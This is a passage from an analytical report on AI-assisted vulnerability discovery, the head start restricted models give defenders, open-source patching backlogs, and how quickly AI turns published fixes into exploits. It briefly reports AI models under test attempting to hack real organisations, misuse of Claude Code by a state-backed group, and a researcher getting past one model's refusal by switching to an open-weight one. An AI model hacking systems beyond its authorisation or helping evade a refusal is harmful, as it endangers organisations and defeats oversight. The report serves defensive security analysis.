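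AISI's results support a more limited version of Uren's claim. In June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which was about as good at separate hacking tasks as the best closed models of February. But it was far behind Mythos Preview, which sometimes finished the simulated attack. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It planned to test Kimi K3, another Chinese model, the same way once its weights were public.

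### From a lag to a head start

A lag of six to seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April would end between early October and early November. Epoch AI's estimate roughly fits that timing. GLM-5.3 was available by mid-October, so the closed models it matched dated from mid-April at the latest, around when Mythos Preview appeared or possibly somewhat earlier. If the same lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September, attackers could download a comparable model around March or April 2027.

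Few defenders get the whole head start. The first Glasswing partners could start in April, but by this estimate the 150 or so organisations that joined on 2 June had four or five months left. An independent researcher who first qualified for access in October had almost no time left. Each month a developer spends vetting applicants shortens their head start by a month, even though the lag between the models stays the same.

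Attackers also need time to put a new model to use, but cost is unlikely to hold them back for long. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models they trailed. Running the largest open models privately takes expensive hardware, which may deter small groups for a while. But in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' general performance within a year.

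A lag measured in months is also a poor measure of how much stronger the restricted model is. GPT-6 Astra got through a hardened network that its predecessor never breached, so defenders with Astra may be able to find many flaws that no open model can. The same lag can therefore help defenders much more after a big jump in capability, provided they can repair the flaws they find.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

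These estimates would be far too generous if older or smaller models could already do what Mythos Preview did. The security company AISLE and the researcher Niels Provos both reported reproducing some of its findings with other models. Other specialists disputed how much that proved, largely because someone repeating a discovery already knows there is something to find.

An invented example shows why knowing where to look helps so much. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (small blocks of code), and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A cheap model recognises 80% of flawed functions, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. A researcher who shows it only the ten flawed functions will report that it found eight. Somebody who runs it over the whole program will get the same eight along with about 5,000 false alarms, and will have to check more than 600 reports for each real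 flaw found.

Pointing the model at the right code also spares it from deciding when to give up on a file, as a real searcher must. It can bring together two pieces of code that look harmless apart, and connecting them may be the hardest step. If the flaw is already public, a newer model's training data may include a description of it. Even after a model recognises a flaw, writing a working exploit for it takes further work.

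The replications can still show that a cheap model can analyze a flaw once it is given the right code, and software around the model can do part of the search. A program could send every function to the model, build a test for each suspected flaw and discard any whose test does not make the software fail. If such a system removed 99% of the false alarms in the example, about 50 would remain alongside the eight real flaws, and a small team could check them all in a few days. In April, Hugging Face similarly credited Mythos Preview's success to the whole system around the model.

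In a convincing replication, researchers would give a model the complete program as it stood before the flaw was fixed, with no hint about where to look or what kind of mistake to expect. The model would have been trained before the flaw became public, and the researchers would set a budget in advance and report every false alarm.

### What would settle the length

Vendors and AI developers already hold much of the missing data on rediscovery. When Anthropic or Project Zero reports a flaw, the maintainer may reply that somebody else had already found it, and further reports may arrive before the fix. Vendors and developers could publish the number of reports, the number of duplicates and the days between them without revealing any unfixed flaw. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, could produce a better figure because its job includes merging duplicate reports. It would also see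 when two companies' models had found the same flaw, which neither company can see alone.

Counts of duplicate reports leave out attackers who keep their discoveries secret. The best available evidence of these secret discoveries is that attackers were already using a flaw when a defender found it. Each time a serious flaw found by AI becomes public, investigators could search old network records for earlier attacks that used it, and report how often they find any. They would miss careful attackers, so the reported rate would be a minimum.

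The most useful test of capability would use a large set of flaws that a restricted model found and vendors have since fixed. Each time a strong open-weight model came out, AISI or a similar body could run it on the old versions of the software and record how many of the flaws it found, the cost, and the number of false alarms. Overall scores don't measure this. If GLM-5.3 found 10% of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, without help, defenders would still have had most of their head start in October, but if it found 80%, any of those flaws still unpatched would have needed urgent attention.

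## Whether defenders turn early access into installed patches

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. It shows that by 2 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Attackers could first have downloaded a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at about that time. Nobody has published how many computers have installed the fixes.

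To remove a flaw during a head start, people have to confirm that the model's finding is real, report it, write and test a fix, adapt the fix to older versions and install it. Glasswing's partners do most of this inside their own companies and publish few results, so the open-source figures show most clearly where the work slows down.

### Two sets of figures for May

Summaries of Glasswing's early results disagree because Anthropic published two sets of numbers on 22 May. Anthropic mostly counted flaws rated high or critical in the text of its update, but counted flaws of every severity on its dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's totals to a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reported how many findings reviewers had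 confirmed.

| 22 May 2026 | High or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

The often-quoted series of 23,019 candidates, 1,587 confirmed, 530 reported and 75 patched takes its first number from the right-hand column and the rest from the left. The matching number of candidates is 6,202, so the series makes the drop look steeper than it was. Reviewers found the 1,587 to be real but judged only 1,094 of them to be of high or critical severity, although Aspen Digital described the 1,587 as real and serious.

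Of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic reported, it sent 1,129 without a full check, at the maintainers' request. It had therefore passed on only 467 checked flaws, although reviewers had confirmed 1,726.

Maintainers seem to have started with the worst flaws. They had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, but only 2% of the others (22 of 1,066). Anthropic said the totals were low because many reports were recent, it had not counted some fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, and maintainers were already overloaded.

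### What changed by November

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported more than 600. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Many of the waiting flaws are minor, though, and maintainers may reasonably decide never to fix some of them.

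How recently the flaws were reported no longer explains much of the delay. In early September, more than 90 days after the May update, the dashboard listed 421 fixes. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of those flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair to maintainers, because nobody had told them about most of the findings. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. Anthropic has not explained the difference in its notes to the dashboard.

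VulnCheck's own research suggests that the ledger's figure is too low. It found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of flaws) credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes, although a flaw can receive a CVE before anyone has fixed it.

VulnCheck also pointed out that the ledger's duplicates had risen from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate means that two of the company's own findings turned out to be the same bug, so the rise does not support VulnCheck's inference that other people were finding the flaws first. An earlier article by the same analyst, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), has better evidence for this concern. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

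The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, but Anthropic has published no matching total of fixes. This is the biggest gap in the record. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that found VulnCheck's criticism partly justified, noted that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained after the May update that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has since released a lot of detail about open-source flaws, but his complaint still holds for the partners. They have to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, but they could safely publish totals.

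### Checking what the model finds

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings before it reports them. A reviewer reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) lists more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities as of early October, about 6,000 of which had been reviewed. By 2 November the models had added almost 9,000 candidates, and the firms had completed a few hundred more reviews.

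In November the firms' reviews confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they examined were real bugs, including some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Severity is much less certain. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers did so for 51.3%. A team that trusted Claude's ratings would spend much of its emergency effort on flaws that could wait.

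Since October, projects have been able to skip the outside review. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends them the model's findings directly, so they get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers had assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid.

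The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) described receiving one e-mail on 5 November that reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

These results are compatible with the professional testers' results. The testers looked only at findings the scanner had rated high or critical, while it had rated 44 of curl's findings low and one medium. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But the difference between a bug and a vulnerability matters a great deal to the volunteers. Stenberg noted that no user had ever run into most of these problems, and said that curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed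 this trivial.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did the sorting themselves, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects. That is still an average of more than 16 reports per project, and each one needs a repair.

### Volunteers and paid teams

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design fixes. Anthropic wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, so it is a misleading guide to the whole queue. A project that fixes one flaw in two weeks and leaves nine untouched would still have an average of two weeks.

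Mozilla's well-staffed team found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The 271 fixes are nearly three times the 97 that Anthropic had counted by 22 May across all the open-source projects on its dashboard.

Firefox is open source too, so the difference lies in how the work is organised. Mozilla pays engineers who know the code and can find, confirm and fix a flaw without waiting for an outside report. Mozilla also controls the release, and most copies of the browser update themselves. By contrast, a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may receive a stranger's report about code that someone else wrote ten years ago.

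Companies that searched their own code with a weaker model also patched quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for business customers, they used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. It did not give the severity of the flaws, so the number is hard to compare with Glasswing's. Still, Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so the result suggests that an organisation with staff and control of its code can patch many vulnerabilities without the restricted model.

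A stronger model mainly gives volunteer maintainers a longer queue of reports unless it comes with people or money. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and offers the service to those that can keep up with verified serious reports. This is sensible, but it leaves out many of the projects that most need help. Open-source maintainers have not always been so far behind. Dark Reading's *Open Source Flaws Take Years to Find* described an older GitHub study in which the average flaw took more than four years to discover but just over a month to fix.

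### From a fix to an installed update

A fix first goes into the newest version of a program, but many organisations run older versions because upgrading might break other software they depend on. Someone has to adapt the fix to each older version still in use, which programmers call backporting. The old code may differ enough that the original fix doesn't work, so each version needs its own testing.

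Sometimes a project repairs its main code but not a released version. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses these omissions, which the researcher Roi Nisimi calls "backport gaps". They used to be very hard to find but are now easy, including for attackers, who can read the public fix. They may also affect Anthropic's total of 629 patched flaws. The company defines a patched flaw in one place as one for which maintainers have released a fix, and in another as one for which a fix "has landed", which might mean only that the fix is in the main code.

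Operators then have to install the update. To measure how long that takes, Durumeric and colleagues repeatedly scanned the internet after researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). About 11% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days after disclosure. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure. When Durumeric's team notified operators of vulnerable machines, those operators were nearly 50% more likely to patch than ones the team had not yet contacted.

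Heartbleed was widely reported, and a site's operator could fix the main problem by updating one component. Nappa and colleagues (2015) studied more ordinary cases in *The Attack of the Clones*, following patches for 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. For the typical flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch by the time an exploit appeared. Programs that updated themselves did better. Some computers had two programs with the same flawed code, and their users often patched only one.

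The best recent figures come from Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which CyberScoop quoted. The report covers more than 13,000 organisations and the vulnerabilities that a US government catalogue lists as known to have been used by attackers.

| Known exploited flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Median number an organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |

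The last row comes from IT Brew's *By the numbers*. These data predate Glasswing, so they show that operators were already falling behind before AI developers began reporting thousands of flaws. They also cover the flaws that operators have most reason to fix quickly. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported have a fix. If operators fully patched those at the 2025 rate of 26%, a typical organisation would have patched about 3 in every 100 of the reported flaws. Programs that update themselves would do much better than this rough estimate, and hospital equipment would probably do worse.

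Operators have had many more fixes to install since then. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cited the security firm Qualys's count of more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. This is probably the most visible sign that large Glasswing partners are turning AI findings into fixes, though the count does not show which flaws a restricted model found. Microsoft's customers have far more changes to test, but not 20 times as many updates to install, because Microsoft combines many fixes into one update.

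### The November outages

In May, ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reported that banks were patching some flaws in days when they might once have taken weeks, and that the extra work could force them to take systems offline more often.

Six months later, several large systems failed within a week. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) listed an Outlook failure that users reported in more than 70 countries on 12 November, a nationwide halt to US flights on the 13th, and trouble reaching accounts at Chase, Bank of America and other banks on the 16th. Apple's services and a classified NSA network went down on the 17th. The organisations blamed ordinary causes, such as a network upgrade, a router or a software release.

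*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks and the NSA had linked the outages to rushed patches for flaws found by AI. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that some of these patches had caused systems to fail. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. But the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related, and Reuters described their causes as unclear. Rushed patching probably caused some of the outages, but nobody has published an investigation showing how many.

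Yuval Itzchakov, a founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Even if each change is as safe as before, ten times as many changes will cause about ten times as many failures. Former security officials gave similar warnings in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

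A made-up example shows when a bank should test a patch before installing it. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million outage, and ten days of testing cuts that chance to 0.2%. Testing then saves $16,000 on average. If a break-in through the unpatched flaw would cost $50 million, the ten-day delay costs more on average than testing saves when the chance of a break-in is above about 1 in 31,000 per day. The bank should therefore install the patch at once if attackers are already using the flaw and it is in a system that anyone can reach over the internet, but test first if the flaw is in an internal program that attackers have ignored.

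Most flaws are less urgent. Of the roughly 100,000 publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. Operators can therefore avoid much of the damage from rushed patching if they know which few flaws are urgent. Inflated severity ratings make those flaws harder to identify, and so would releasing thousands of fixes without saying which matter most.

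### Fixes written by models

Developers hope that models will relieve the bottleneck by also writing the repairs. curl's experience is one of the few public tests. Many of the 45 reports came with a proposed patch. Stenberg wrote that a few patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The team still dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks.

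That error shows why a model's patch needs a reviewer who understands the program. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's programme requires a person to approve every patch before anyone applies it, and that Anthropic's $35 million credit fund would partly support patching. With a good patch, the reviewer can spend half an hour reading instead of an afternoon writing.

Models may save more time by proving that a flaw is real. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that a report with a working exploit attached was "basically job done for an engineer", who could verify it immediately. He said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier and that Anthropic's were now as good as people's, sometimes better. OpenSSL and curl are both well run by experienced maintainers, yet they judged the same company's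 reports quite differently, so a small project can't assume that the reports it receives will be either excellent or trivial.

The 2,100 repairs that companies made with Claude Security are the largest published result for model-assisted fixing. Anthropic did not say how many of those patches the model wrote without human changes, or how many later caused problems. Backporting may suit models particularly well, because a correct fix already exists and the programmer can check the adapted version against it. There are no comparable figures for backporting yet.

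### A figure that would show success

A useful measure of whether a restricted period worked would be the share of serious flaws for which at least 90% of affected machines had the fix on the day attackers could get a comparable model. The number of flaws found is a poor measure, since each one adds to the danger if nobody repairs it. The number of fixes is better but still doesn't show whether they were installed.

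Suppose defenders with early access to a restricted model find 1,000 serious flaws. By the day attackers catch up, maintainers have released fixes for 600, and 350 of those fixes have reached 90% of the affected machines. The score is 35% (350 of 1,000). Some of those flaws would have gone away without early access, so the gain from early access is smaller than the score. If similar organisations without access had removed 20% of the same kinds of flaws by then, early access would have added 15 percentage points.

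Glasswing's gradual expansion offers a rough way to make that comparison. Investigators could run the same model on the software that the April and June members were using at the start of June and count the serious flaws that remained. The April group included many of the richest companies in the industry, so investigators would have to compare organisations of similar size and staffing.

Much of the data on installation already exists. Makers of browsers and operating systems can often see which versions people are running, and researchers can scan public servers, as they did for Heartbleed. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported, so an equivalent score across all severities could not have been much higher on that date. The score for serious flaws alone was probably higher, as it was in May. The score for the partners' own products could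 be anywhere from very low to very high. Each partner could settle this by publishing how many serious flaws it found, how many it fixed and how many of its customers have installed the fixes.

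## How quickly attackers exploit a published fix

A published fix protects the people who install it, but attackers can study it to find the flaw and break into computers that still run the old version. Until recently, a specialist needed days or weeks to turn a fix into a working exploit, which gave careful organisations time to update. AI models can now do it in hours, so a programme that produces fixes faster than users install them may put some users in more danger.

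### Why a fix gives away the flaw

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what changed. Often the programmers have added a check that rejects a dangerous input, which shows what the old version failed to reject. Companies such as Microsoft release the finished program without its source code, which makes the comparison harder but does not prevent it.

Open-source developers discuss and store their changes in public, so a fix is usually visible before the release that contains it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 19 days for 18 security fixes in the Firefox browser. During that gap, attackers could study a fix that ordinary users could not yet install.

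Linux developers have often tried to keep attackers from noticing a security fix by publishing it without comment and explaining its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. The blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how this failed in May, when an outsider noticed one such change, realised what it was for and announced it. jefftk then showed the change to three AI models. All three identified it as a security fix when given the full record of the change. When given only the altered lines, one called a security fix certain, one probable and one unlikely. jefftk ran each test once and did not try any harmless changes, so the results don't show how many false alarms the models would raise. But attackers can now cheaply run a model on every change a project makes.

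A fix can also expose flaws in other programs. The security firm Calif used AI and the published fixes for a weakness in two web servers, nginx and Apache, to find the same weakness in Microsoft's IIS and two other products. Calif told the makers of those three products and published its account early, reasoning that any capable model could work out the attack from the fixes.

### Evidence from before the models

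*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that builds an exploit without an expert by comparing a program's versions before and after a fix. In tests on five flaws in Microsoft programs, it produced an exploit for each one, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. It worked only where the fix added a check, and none of its three techniques succeeded on all five flaws.

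Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits, because the system automated only one of the many steps an attacker needs. The objection was partly fair. Three of the exploits at first only crashed the program, and the researchers had to repeat the attack until they gained control. The other two exposed protected files and froze the computer.

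Brumley and colleagues were mainly worried about how vendors distribute patches. It took about 24 hours for 80% of computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch, so an attacker who received it first could have attacked many of the other computers before they could download it.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software to find malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited were disclosed. It found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited before disclosure. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly against few targets, and attacks using 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

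Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times after disclosure. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because they counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Vendors also tend to release the fix at about the time of disclosure, so the data cannot show how much attackers learned from the fix rather than the announcement. Still, the study suggests that a secret flaw mostly endangers a few chosen targets, and that making it public extends the danger to anybody who is slow to update.

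### What Mythos Preview did with old fixes

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude models fixes for flaws in Firefox and in the kernel, or core, of Windows. Each model saw the changed source code for Firefox, but for Windows it had only the compiled programs, some analysis of how they differed, and Microsoft's public notice.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
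| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next best Claude model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each on average. By comparison, Microsoft's automatic service for business customers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and does not force a restart until day 11.

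The tests left out several things an attacker has to do. The researchers identified the Firefox security fixes for the models, whereas an attacker must first pick them out from other changes. They also tested Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences. The Windows flaws help only an intruder who can already run programs on the computer. Xiao and colleagues concluded that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. That is generous to the model, which failed on more than half of the flaws in each test.

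Even so, an attacker needs only one success, and it is hard to predict which attempts will fail. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and wrote a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. An organisation that used those ratings to decide which updates could wait would have left its computers open to that exploit.

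Project Zero now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which is why it ended its rollout period. Silvanovich called this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". It is a cautious planning assumption, since nobody has shown that attackers exploit the average fix at once. Brumley and colleagues similarly advised treating anyone who has a patch as already having the exploit.

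### Ten minutes in August

The best-known report of an almost immediate response to a fix concerns cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helped write the fix, said in a post that Willison (2026) quoted that his website was receiving requests of the kind the fix was meant to block "within about ten minutes (!)" of the fix becoming visible. He inferred that automated systems were watching public code for changes.

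Madhavapeddy's inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. Automated scanners constantly send similar requests to websites, whether or not the sites use cohttp. Comparing the requests with the site's traffic in the days before the fix would show whether anything had changed. The requests were only probes, and he did not report a break-in.

He had firmer evidence that a hint was enough to find the flaw. Claude Fable refused the task, but after he switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, his own AI agents found the flaw from very little information. According to Casco's *What We're Watching*, an agent also found related weaknesses and built an exploit in under a minute.

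Users were exposed for much longer than ten minutes. According to OSV's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the reporter notified the OCaml security team on 11 August, the fix became visible on the 14th, and the maintainers released it on the 20th. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue, OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), appeared on the 29th. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the library as vulnerable after that, in every version of the Debian operating system it covered.

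### What time-to-exploit figures count

Security companies often summarise the danger with one number, the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation. The most dramatic figures come from the website Zero Day Clock, which draws on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021 and four hours in 2024. By extending a curve fitted to these medians, the site forecasts a median of one hour in 2027 and eventually one minute, and Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* repeated those forecasts.

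Attackers have probably become faster, but the site's counting method exaggerates the change. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, pointed out that almost nobody systematically recorded exploited flaws in 2018. A flaw that attackers used that year may therefore be dated much later, when somebody first noticed the exploitation. He also complained that the site does not clearly define an exploit.

Data from recent years make attackers seem faster than they are, because the slower exploits have not happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws 1, 5, 20, 60, 200, 400, 500, 700, 900 and 1,000 days after disclosure. The median is 300 days, but a count made 90 days after disclosure includes only the first four, which have a median of 12.5 days. Attackers in a recent year will therefore seem much faster than those in an older year, even if they behave the same way.

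Measured exploit times also depend on when the count starts. Zero Day Clock starts counting when a flaw appears in the US government's vulnerability database, and records any earlier exploit as a zero-day with a time of zero. An attacker who used the cohttp flaw ten minutes after the fix became visible would have been about 15 days ahead of the catalogue entry. The site would have counted a zero-day, even though the attacker had learned of the flaw from its fix. Catalogue delays are growing as reports increase. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said that GitHub used to assign catalogue numbers in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. Such delays can make attackers look faster even if their speed hasn't changed.

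Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports that the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* takes the negative number to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

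A mean cannot show how common that is. If attackers exploited nine flaws 26 days after the patch and one flaw 304 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, yet an organisation that updated within three weeks would have patched nine of the ten before attackers exploited them. The mean and median can also differ widely in real data. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* reports a mean of 21 days from a flaw's publication to a functional exploit, but a median of three.

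A negative number is also poor evidence about exploits derived from patches, since an attacker who strikes before the patch cannot have learned from it. Attackers often exploit the same flaw both before and after it is patched. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more did afterwards. A figure based on the first attack leaves out the later groups, and only those might have been stopped by a faster update.

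The claim that zero-days have become more important has better support. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quoted a finding by the Five Eyes agencies that attackers first used most of 2023's top exploited flaws as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. The agencies also found that attackers have the most success within two years of disclosure, so flaws remain useful to them long after the first attack.

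These figures describe only flaws that somebody exploited. Estimates of the share of flaws that are exploited vary with what people count and how well they can detect attacks. KnowBe4's *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* gives less than 1% from the site's data, 2% from its author's own tracking and 4% from CISA. The 1.4% of 2026 flaws known to have been exploited is in the same range. Even if attackers had exploited half of those within a day, that would be only 0.7% of the year's total. A median time to exploit of one day therefore doesn't mean that attackers will probably exploit a given flaw tomorrow.

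The low share partly reflects how much work an exploit used to take. If a model can write one for $2,000, attackers may try to exploit flaws that were not previously worth an expert's time, so past rates may not predict future ones well.

### Attacks with an AI behind them

The clearest cases of AI systems attacking real organisations are accidents. OpenAI had its own records when it identified its models as the intruder at Hugging Face. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models it was testing had tried to hack real organisations (Cimpanu, 2026, *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*). The attribution is strong because the people running the models could see what the models did. But no criminal was directing them, so these incidents are little evidence of how often criminals use AI.

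In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, partly to find flaws and write exploits. Anthropic had similar access to records, so the model's role is well supported, but outsiders have less evidence of who the users were.

A victim usually sees only the commands that reach its computers. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two flaws in the help-desk program Zammad to break into DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteers who report vulnerabilities. Borecraft's *Security Bulletins* reports DIVD's conclusion that an autonomous AI agent drove the attack. DIVD has the expertise to make that judgement, but a skilled person using ordinary automation can leave similar traces. Even if an agent carried out the intrusion, a human may have found the flaws. The model developer's records could settle both points, but the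 developer would have none if the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves.

The cohttp probes are even weaker evidence, because a simple scanner could have sent them. The attackers who targeted PHP in October also had more than the fix to work from, because details and a demonstration video had leaked, as Willison noted.

### When more fixes mean more danger

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 computers have a flaw, and their owners install the fix at a steady pace. Each day that one computer remains unpatched while attackers have an exploit counts as one computer-day of exposure.

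| Time until everyone has the fix | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 7 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0 | 450 | 4,050 |
| 100 days | 24,500 | 43,245 | 49,005 |

Faster exploits double the exposure of the group that patches slowly, and they also expose the group that patches quickly, which used to be completely safe.

By Rescorla's reasoning, publishing the fix is still worthwhile if attackers were likely enough to find the flaw themselves. Suppose attackers who found it could have used it secretly for 30 days before the vendor released a fix. The total exposure would be 35,000 computer-days for the quick group and 80,000 for the slow one. If exploits arrive a day after the fix, publishing now is better for the quick group when the chance of attackers finding the flaw themselves is above about 12%, and for the slow group when it is above 61%.

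Attackers ignore most fixes, which lowers both thresholds. But a large number of fixes can also slow down everyone who has to install them. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) expected Glasswing to release a large number of patches, and warned that attackers could use each one to work out an exploit. If the volume means a hospital takes 100 days to install each update instead of ten, the hospital becomes more exposed to every flaw on its computers, including those that no AI found.

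Early access is therefore most valuable for software that updates itself. For software that people update by hand, a developer could make users less safe during the early-access period if it gives maintainers a model but doesn't help users install the resulting fixes. Maintainers can reduce that risk by fixing the flaws attackers are most likely to find first and combining minor fixes into fewer releases.

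### Closing the gap

Vendors have begun to release fixes faster. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Microsoft can deliver some urgent fixes without a restart, which removes one common reason to delay installing them. Automatic installation helps most where a faulty update would be only a nuisance, as on a home computer.

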